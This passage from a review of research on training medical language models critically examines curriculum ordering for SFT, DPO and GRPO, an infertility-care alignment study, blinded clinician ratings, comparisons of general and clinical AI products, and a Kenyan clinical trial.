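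Part of the gain may still come from giving hard pairs less influence, since the step size fell after the first tenth of training and may have been smallest for the hardest pairs. Weighting pairs by score gap, without ordering them, produced some of the same improvement. Training from hard to easy, or with a constant step size, would help separate the effect of order from the effect of giving hard pairs less influence.

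Ordering examples by question complexity alone scored only 0.04 higher on MT-Bench than random stages, and slightly lower than ordinary DPO. This is a reason for caution in medicine, where the most readily available measure of difficulty is how many people fail an exam question, which describes the question rather than a pair of answers.

Pang and colleagues also found that DPO worked better with pairs sorted from wide to narrow gaps than with random order. However, they show this result only in charts, and the gains they report as numbers come from combining sorting with a switch to SFT for the narrowest gaps. With Llama 3 8B, the combined method won 14.4% of length-controlled comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, another general test, while ordinary DPO won 9.4%. On Arena-Hard, the combined method did worse, winning 16.6% of comparisons while ordinary DPO won 20.4%. Another team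 had trained and released the ordinary DPO model, so differences in training settings could explain part of either result.

The combined method also depends heavily on which pairs count as hard. Pang and colleagues swapped the tenth of pairs with the narrowest gaps for the next-narrowest tenth, so that SFT was applied to the wrong group. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Clinical pairs with narrow gaps would be difficult to sort this precisely, because an LLM judge's errors can easily be larger than the gaps.

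### Five ways to order a medical exam

The most direct medical test of the order of training examples is *Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering*, by Yang, Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2024). They trained models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams, translated into English. The exam records include candidates' answers, so the researchers could define a question's difficulty as the share of candidates who got it wrong.

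The researchers also tried using language models to measure the difficulty of each question. Six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the medical model Meditron 70B, answered every question. A question's difficulty was one minus the average probability that these models gave to the correct answer.

The researchers compared five planned orders of the training questions with random shuffling. The planned orders came from human education, where teachers may cover one topic at a time (blocking) or rotate through several (interleaving). The researchers used SFT to train TinyLlama 1.1B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on the questions only once, because a second pass would have jumped from the hardest question back to the easiest.

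They then tested the models on held-out Polish questions and on two other sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA. Each accuracy in the table is an average over the four models and three tests, with five runs of each combination.

| Order | Arrangement | Human difficulty | Model-made difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Random | 37.41% | – |
| Blocked | One topic at a time | 37.47% | – |
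| Interleaved | Rotating through topics | 38.07% | – |
| Curriculum | Easiest to hardest | 37.46% | 37.83% |
| Blocked curriculum | Easiest to hardest within each topic | 37.45% | 37.78% |
| Interleaved curriculum | Rotating through topics, harder each time | 37.48% | 38.25% |

Ordering the training examples from easy to hard by human difficulty raised average accuracy by 0.05 percentage points over shuffling, or one extra correct answer in 2,000. The average is small because larger gains and losses offset each other. Accuracy rose by 1.13 points on the Polish questions but fell by 1.05 on MedQA. It rose for both Llama 2 models, by 0.34 and 1.11 points, and fell by 0.61 for TinyLlama and 0.66 for Mistral.

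The hard questions had little chance to affect the models, because there were so few questions that each run had at most about 110 updates, and the step size fell steadily from the first update to the last. The researchers chose the step size and batch size that worked best with shuffled questions, which may have favoured shuffling slightly.

### Why the best of five orders looks too good

Yang and colleagues report a much larger figure in their abstract, a best gain of 1.81 percentage points. It comes from a single test on MedMCQA, where the interleaved curriculum with difficulty rated by a model scored 38.09% and shuffling scored 36.28%.

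Choosing the best training order after seeing all the results exaggerates the benefit of ordering. Suppose order made no difference, and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An order chosen in advance would show no gain on average, but the best of five orders would show an average gain of about 0.58 points, because the highest of five random draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

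The gain of 1.81 points is the largest from an even larger set of 24 comparisons with shuffling, because the two measures of difficulty produce eight distinct planned orders, each scored on three tests. Yang and colleagues also report an average gain of 1.02 points across tests, but this too uses the best order for each test. They found both gains statistically significant with a paired t-test. The t-test can't correct for the selection, since gains chosen for being the largest will nearly always be above zero.

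The gain over shuffling averages 0.31 points across all eight orders and three tests, and even this may be slightly too high. All eight orders beat shuffling on the Polish questions and on MedMCQA, including the blocked order, which ignores difficulty. Perhaps every kind of planning helps a little. But all eight orders are compared with the same shuffled score on each test, so they would all look better if the shuffled runs happened to do badly.

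A fairer approach is to choose an order on one test and check it on another. A developer who chose the curriculum based on human difficulty because it did best on the Polish questions would have lost about a point on MedQA. The order that raised the MedMCQA score by 1.81 points raised the MedQA score by only 0.03.

TinyLlama had the largest gain of the four models, 1.44 points with its best order. But its average accuracy after shuffled training was 20.4%, about what random guessing among five options would achieve, so its gain is also weak evidence about how to order medical training examples.

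### Interleaving and model-made difficulty

Interleaving topics, which doesn't depend on difficulty, gave the most consistent result. It beat shuffling on average for every model and on every test, with a mean gain of 0.66 points. This is somewhat surprising because shuffling also mixes topics, only less regularly.

The advantage was less consistent when software sorted the questions into topics by similarity of meaning. By the study's figures, interleaving then gained 0.39 points on average but did worse than shuffling for Llama 2 7B and Mistral. The interleaved curriculum's mean, the highest in the main experiment, fell from 38.25% to 37.52%. Its earlier success therefore depended on particular topic labels as well as the order of difficulty.

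All three kinds of curriculum worked better with measures of difficulty from models than from humans, by 0.33 to 0.77 points, though these differences were significant only at the lenient 10% level. A plausible explanation is that a question medical students often get wrong, perhaps because its topic is rarely taught, may be easy for a model whose training data covered the topic many times. If the benefit is real, developers can get a usable order without paying experts to rate difficulty. However, the six models' measures of difficulty were only moderately correlated, with an average correlation of 0.54.

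The best result for a plain curriculum comes from a larger follow-up, in which Yang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on about 11,400 MedQA questions, again using difficulty ratings from a model. Average accuracy was 45.54% with shuffling and 46.24% with questions ordered from easy to hard, a gain of 0.70 points. Interleaving gained only 0.22 points on average. The curriculum scored highest on all three tests, which is encouraging, but the follow-up used a single model, and a different order had done best on the smaller dataset.

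All four models are far behind current systems, and nobody has shown that a newer model would respond to order in the same way. The models learned to produce only the letter of the correct option, so the experiment measured accuracy on exams but not depth. It also did not involve preference pairs. The results give little indication of whether a curriculum of clinicians' corrections would work better or worse than one of exam questions.

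### Staged reinforcement learning in medicine

Later medical projects have mostly moved from SFT on exam letters to reinforcement learning in stages. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, used GRPO to teach models to reason about medical questions while searching a library of papers, guidelines and textbooks. Each of the three stages rewards something different:

- Reasoning: a correct answer, reasoning that resembles reference solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and at least three searches.
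- Retrieval: a correct answer, documents that rank high in the hierarchy of medical evidence, and reasoning that makes use of them.
- Final answer: a correct answer in the required format.

The curriculum in Med-R³ changes the rewards from stage to stage, but the model trains on the same 10,521 questions in every stage. Difficulty affects only which questions enter the dataset, since the researchers removed those that were too easy for DeepSeek-R1 and those it consistently failed.

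Lu and colleagues tested the order of these rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways, each for three passes through the data, and averaged its scores over nine medical test sets.

| Rewards, in order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, retrieval, final answer | 56.03 |
| Retrieval, reasoning, final answer | 54.64 |
| Reasoning, retrieval | 54.34 |
| All rewards at once | 53.33 |
| Reasoning, final answer | 52.61 |
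| Retrieval, final answer | 51.79 |

The planned order beat the all-at-once version by 2.70 points. Some of this gain may come from the final stage, which rewards almost nothing but correct answers, the same thing most of the tests measure. The final stage can't explain the whole gain, because the version without it also beat the all-at-once version, by about one point.

Swapping the first two stages is a cleaner test of order, since both versions train on the same rewards for the same time and end in the same way. The planned order scored 1.39 points higher. Lu and colleagues argue that a model has to reason reasonably well before it can tell what it needs to look up. This makes sense clinically, because someone who doesn't suspect a drug interaction won't search for one. But Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and a difference of this size could be due to chance.

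In *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used language as the measure of difficulty when training models to answer medical questions in 13 languages. Training with GRPO starts with languages in which the models already do fairly well, such as French and Japanese, then moves to a middle group that includes Korean and Turkish, and ends with a group that includes Amharic and Yoruba. Native speakers and people with medical training checked the questions, but automated graders provided the feedback during training.

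Reversing the order cut the share of answers that the 7B model wrote in the language of the question from 85.2% to 64.2%. Onyame and colleagues conclude that order strongly affects how well skills transfer to underrepresented languages.

However, the reversed run may have differed in its mix of languages as well as their order. The study's formula draws 85% of each new phase's questions from the previous phase's mixture, so the final phase in the planned order is about 72% first-group languages, 13% middle-group and 15% last-group. If the reversed run followed the same rule, Amharic, Yoruba and the other languages in their group would have dominated training, and French and Japanese would have made up very little of it.

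A reversed run also can't show that the planned order beats random order. The closest thing to a shuffled control is a single-stage version of GRPO, which gave medically correct answers 38.5% of the time, against 54.4% for the staged version. But the staged version had first gone through SFT that mixes English clinical terms with the patient's language, and the single-stage version apparently had not. This SFT alone reached 50.0%, so the staged GRPO added only 4.3 points. Running single-stage GRPO after the same SFT would show how much of that gain came from the order.

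*Fleming-R1* (2025) comes closer to the usual idea of a curriculum. A language model labels each medical question as easy, moderate or difficult, depending on whether it needs basic knowledge, intermediate reasoning or specialist expertise, and reinforcement learning proceeds from easy to difficult. But SFT first teaches the model to imitate a larger model's solutions to complex problems, so training as a whole doesn't run from easy to hard. The labels may also fit GRPO poorly. With GRPO, a model learns most from questions it gets right about half the time, and a question about a rare disease can be easy for a model if its earlier training covered that disease.

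Some medical training frameworks combine a curriculum with other changes, such as memory components and fine-tuning methods that use less compute. Even a large improvement over other medical models doesn't show that the order of the examples caused it, unless researchers also train the same framework on the same data in shuffled order.

### Order in reinforcement learning outside medicine

Studies in other subjects have compared a plain easy-to-hard schedule with a balanced mix of all difficulty levels, with mixed results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes this comparison on tasks including Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and Countdown, where the goal is to find a calculation that reaches a target number.

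| Test questions | Balanced mix | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, trivial | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Blocksworld, hard | 26.3% | 5.8% |
| Countdown, trivial | 96.1% | 57.7% |
| Countdown, hard | 18.1% | 31.5% |
| Mathematics, trivial | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Mathematics, hard | 46.3% | 46.7% |

The curriculum improved results on hard Countdown problems, made them much worse on hard Blocksworld problems and hardly changed them in mathematics. Tuning the schedule didn't remove the inconsistency. One gradual schedule reached 41.0% on hard Countdown problems but only 10.5% on hard Blocksworld problems, while another reached 18.9% on Countdown and 32.9% on Blocksworld.

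After finishing its training on hard problems, the model failed about half of the simplest Blocksworld puzzles, which the balanced model almost always solved. This drop looks like forgetting. A medical model that finished its training on rare diseases could similarly get worse at common complaints, which make up most of what patients ask about. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing earlier questions into later stages, as Onyame and colleagues did with languages. Developers also need to test the finished model on easy questions, because a test of only hard cases would not show the loss.

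Newer experiments don't show a reliable benefit either. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for ordering examples by difficulty over random order on synthetic reasoning problems, across several model families and with both SFT and reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), the best schedule depended on the task. Easy-to-hard order did best on Sudoku (20.5%, against 16.4% for random order), a mixed schedule did best on one set of mathematical reasoning problems, and random order did best on programming.

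These results are less favourable than those for preference pairs, which may be due to the reliability of the labels. Sorting AI-rated pairs by score gap also puts the most reliable labels first, but sorting Sudoku puzzles by difficulty does not, because even a hard puzzle has a definite solution. This explanation would fit the finding by Li and colleagues that sorting by score gap helped while sorting by question complexity alone did not, although combining the two brought a further gain.

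If this explanation is right, a curriculum should help less when clinicians' labels are reliable even where the score gap is narrow, as with the timing of the warfarin patient's blood test. Developers could test this by having several clinicians label each pair, then comparing models trained on the pairs ordered by clinician agreement, by score gap, and at random.

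## Blinded judgement by clinicians

Most of the experiments on training order used exam keys or language models to score answers. Clinicians who read answers without knowing which model wrote them may rank the models differently. In one study of infertility treatment, doctors favoured the model that had received less alignment, although the evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests.

### Four approaches to infertility records

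In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu and colleagues used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Given a patient's test results, scans and history, a model had to state the type of infertility, give an initial diagnosis, and choose a treatment (such as IVF), a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries, and a starting dose. It also had to explain its reasoning. The records contained the doctors' decisions but no full explanations, so GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the training data, following six example cases that two physicians had prepared.

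The researchers first trained OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model based on Llama 3, with SFT. For further alignment they selected 1,678 examples in three layers of difficulty. The bottom layer had 1,000 varied cases, including about 700 that the SFT model had got wrong. The middle layer had 628 cases from categories that the model often confused, and the top layer had 50 cases of two rare or difficult treatments. The researchers used the layers to select cases and don't describe presenting them in any order, so this was not a curriculum.

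They compared the SFT model with three versions built on it:

- DPO: the preferred answer was the recorded plan with its GPT-4o reasoning, and the rejected answer was the SFT model's own.
- GRPO: the model wrote five answers to each case and earned a reward for matching the record. Treatment and regimen had a weight of 0.3 each, and infertility type and dose 0.2 each. A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned full marks, and one within 50 units earned half.
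- In-context learning: the model had no further training, but its prompt included two treatment guidelines and an instruction to use them only when unsure.

None of this training data came from doctors comparing two answers. GRPO rewarded agreement with one hospital's past decisions, but not reasoning or the initial diagnosis. In every DPO pair, the record was labelled better than the model's answer, even in 300 cases that the researchers had included because the model got the treatment and regimen right. So whichever model the doctors preferred, the results would reveal little about learning from expert preferences.

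| Version | Infertility type | Treatment | Regimen | Average of the three | At least one correct diagnosis | Average dose error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.57% | 73.81% | 63.70% | 76.69% | 87.45% | 43.88 |
| In-context learning | 90.83% | 74.76% | 59.44% | 75.01% | 87.21% | 48.38 |
| DPO | 92.20% | 75.03% | 60.90% | 76.04% | 41.29% | 45.12 |
| GRPO | 92.57% | 76.49% | 62.36% | 77.14% | 89.40% | 44.94 |

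GRPO had the best average accuracy, but it led SFT by only 0.45 percentage points. On the 821 test cases, it matched the recorded treatment about 22 more times than SFT but matched the recorded regimen about 11 fewer times. The improvement in matching treatments was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.118). GRPO's dose error was also slightly larger, so it did worse than SFT on regimen and dose, two of the four decisions that earned a reward.

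None of the models had learned much about choosing a regimen. GRPO's F1 score, averaged over the 12 regimens, was 6.9%. A model that named the same regimen for every patient and was right as often as GRPO would have scored about 6.4%.

DPO halved the share of cases in which the model gave at least one of the recorded diagnoses. Longer training also damaged other decisions, and treatment accuracy fell from 75% after one pass through the pairs to 12% after two. The November 2025 preprint of *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* suggests that long stretches of identical text in the two answers diluted the training signal. Another possible explanation is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one.

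The two versions of the study disagree about the data used for alignment. According to the preprint, the researchers collected the SFT model's answers to both training and test cases for this stage, which could have let test cases into training. In the journal article of September 2026, they write that they checked for overlap and found none. The accuracy figures are the same in both versions.

### Two doctors and 100 cases

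Two specialists in reproductive medicine rated the SFT and GRPO models' answers to 100 cases from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. Both specialists coauthored the study. They did not rate any answers from the DPO model, so their ratings can't be used to judge preference training.

| Quality | SFT | GRPO | Effect size | Adjusted P, preprint | Adjusted P, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
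| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | 0.13 | Not significant | 0.21 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.07 |
| Feasibility of treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.06 |

The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and a value of about 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The preprint's abstract gives unadjusted P-values of 0.035 for reasoning and 0.019 for feasibility, but its text gives 0.033 and 0.015, which fit the effect sizes better. The discrepancy matters because applying the preprint's correction for three comparisons to the abstract's figures raises both to about 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

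For the journal article, the researchers used a test better suited to ratings and a stricter correction, and neither difference was significant. They now describe the SFT ratings as "directionally higher", whereas in the preprint they wrote that clinicians "consistently prefer" the SFT model.

The two doctors also agreed only about as often as chance would predict. Nearly all their scores were 3, 4 or 5, in proportions of about 14%, 62% and 24%. The researchers point out that the doctors' scores were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time, but two people picking scores at random in those proportions would be that close 93% of the time. They would also give exactly the same score 46% of the time, while the doctors did so 41% of the time. ClinAlign's physicians agreed more than these doctors did, though still only moderately, when they chose between answers.

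The doctors found unsupported statements in 18.5% of their readings of SFT answers and 15% of their readings of GRPO answers. Of these 67 findings, 55 were harmless additions, such as an invented breast cyst, and 10 could have been dangerous if someone had acted on them. The researchers don't report how many of those 10 came from each model.

The largest difference appeared when the doctors picked the best of three answers. They chose SFT 51.2% of the time, GRPO 26.2% and the original physician's plan 22.6% (22.7% in the preprint). Even a slight preference counts as a full vote here, which may be why this gap looks much wider than the gap in ratings. Most of the gap also came from one doctor, who preferred SFT to GRPO in 77.5% of cases. The other did so in 54%, which could easily be chance with 100 cases.

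The third answer was only partly the original physician's. GPT-4o had written the answer's reasoning to fit the recorded decisions, and two specialists had edited it. The answer's low score is therefore weak evidence that either model planned treatment better than the hospital's doctors.

### Is there an alignment paradox?

Liu and colleagues define the alignment paradox as training that makes a model more accurate by automatic measures but lowers doctors' opinion of its reasoning and treatment plans. The paradox requires both effects to be real, and the study establishes neither. The researchers also cite GRPO's worse results for ICSI, the injection of a single sperm into an egg. But those results come from the automatic measures, so they show that GRPO was less accurate for some patients, not that doctors distrusted accurate answers.

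A simpler explanation is that the automatic score and the doctors measured different things. The score uses the recorded plan as the correct answer, but the doctors chose that plan least often. Their feasibility ratings were also almost unrelated to whether a model's plan matched the record. GRPO answers with exactly the recorded dose averaged 4.07, and the rest averaged 4.10. Several plans may have been reasonable for many of these patients, or the doctors may have judged how sensible the whole answer sounded without checking each decision. Either possibility could explain why a model got slightly better at matching the records but did no better in the doctors' judgement.

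The researchers' explanation for the doctors' preference is still plausible. GRPO's reward didn't score the reasoning, so it didn't penalize the model for explaining itself less clearly, whereas SFT trained the model to imitate complete explanations. Developers could test this by adding a physician-written rubric for reasoning to the reward. They would also need to give a copy of the SFT model more SFT on the same 1,678 examples, because the GRPO model had extra training on them.

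### What blinded clinicians reward

In another study, clinicians did prefer the model with more alignment. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people with experience of mental illness about what they valued in therapy, then used a form of DPO to train a model on several qualities at once, including empathy, trust and safety. Blinded clinicians preferred its answers to the original model's on every quality. However, their agreement on overall preference was barely better than chance (0.048), and they didn't compare the model with an SFT version. The preferences also came from patients rather than clinicians.

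A language model playing the part of patients judged the same answers and greatly exaggerated the improvement. On questions where most clinicians favoured one of the two models, the clinicians chose the aligned model 64 times and the original about 27 times. The simulated patients chose the aligned model every time. Automatic comparisons also showed that the results depend on which quality the training rewards. A version trained only on empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety. Adding safety to the training lowered the empathy figure to 77.6% and raised the safety figure to 62.6%.

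Presentation can also influence clinicians' ratings. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), blinded raters gave an AI system's answers about diabetes an average of 4.37 out of 5, and clinicians' answers 3.58. The gap was widest for empathy and for advice the patient could act on, while major safety concerns were equally rare for both. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers to real clinical questions did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited. A blinded preference is good evidence that doctors like an answer, but they may not have checked it.

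Hiding the source of an answer doesn't always keep raters from recognizing it. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that expert raters could still recognize answers from systems that looked up guidelines, so the researchers based their conclusions on measures that didn't depend on the raters. Liu and colleagues removed labels and shuffled the answers, but they acknowledge that the doctors may have recognized some sources. Asking raters to guess which model wrote each answer is an easy way to check whether the blinding worked.

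Larger panels would help with disagreement between doctors. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of 9,217 answers scored by 160 clinicians, and a judging model called PrecepTron trained on a small number of physicians' examples. Scores from leading general models often differed from physicians' scores and from one another, while PrecepTron's scores were consistent with physicians' and reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. Such a model could be used to compare SFT, DPO and GRPO on thousands of cases instead of 100. But if physicians tend to reward polished answers, a model trained on their scores will probably score those answers higher too.

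### General models against clinical products

If specialized training reliably improved clinical answers, one might expect medical products to beat general chatbots. A team at NYU Langone Health tested this in a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the team compared two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

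| System | Open-ended medical conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on real queries from physicians and on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where Gemini scored 97.4% and the clinical tools just under 90%. Newer general models have since overtaken all three, so a hospital has good reason to ask for evidence before paying for a specialized product.

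The comparison doesn't show that specialized training fails, though. heise's *Medicine* notes that vendors advertise both training on medical data and retrieval, in which the software looks up documents before answering. Each product also has its own underlying model, instructions and limits on what it will answer. Any of these could account for a gap of 15 or 25 points. To isolate the effect of training, the team would have needed to compare the same underlying model with and without it, giving both versions the same documents to search.

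Studies of other products have the same problem, even when the specialized product scores higher. In *GastroGPT*, blinded experts rated a system customized for gastroenterology 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4. Those were much older general models, and the test had only ten simulated cases. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it cautions that the models also differed in generation, scale and overall ability.

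A fairer comparison keeps the model family and size fixed. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* does this for MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, and finds that it lost only a little general ability through specialization. MedGemma also beat much larger general models on some medical image tasks. But this comparison measures the effect of a whole programme of medical training, and clinicians' preferences would be at most one part of it. A systematic review by Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, also says it is unclear how fine-tuning and retrieval compare in effectiveness.

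### From better answers to better care

Doctors may prefer an answer that makes no difference to what happens to the patient. The closest evidence comes from a large trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI tool that checked their notes. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), so the trial tested a general model rather than one trained on clinicians' preferences.

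Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. The odds that they rated the diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the officer had the tool. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

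Better advice may have had little effect partly because officers often didn't follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious warning. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in 28.4% of cases.

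Patients can also fail to benefit from a good answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, three older models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of written scenarios when tested alone. People who used the same models for the scenarios identified them less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using other sources. Neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted this failure. A model that doctors train to give more complete answers could still fail this way if patients leave out important symptoms or miss the main point of the answer.

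Showing that a particular training method improves patients' health would take a very large trial. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients when clinicians use an SFT model, and further training on doctors' preferences cuts this to 1.8%. A trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomized clinicians rather than patients. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 10,000 patients in total.

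*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between the outcomes that matter most and those that researchers can clearly attribute to the model. For patients who take warfarin and start an interacting antibiotic, a trial could record how many have an INR test three to five days after the first antibiotic dose. This would show within a week whether the doctor's correction had changed anyone's care. Serious bleeding matters more, but it is much rarer and has many other causes.
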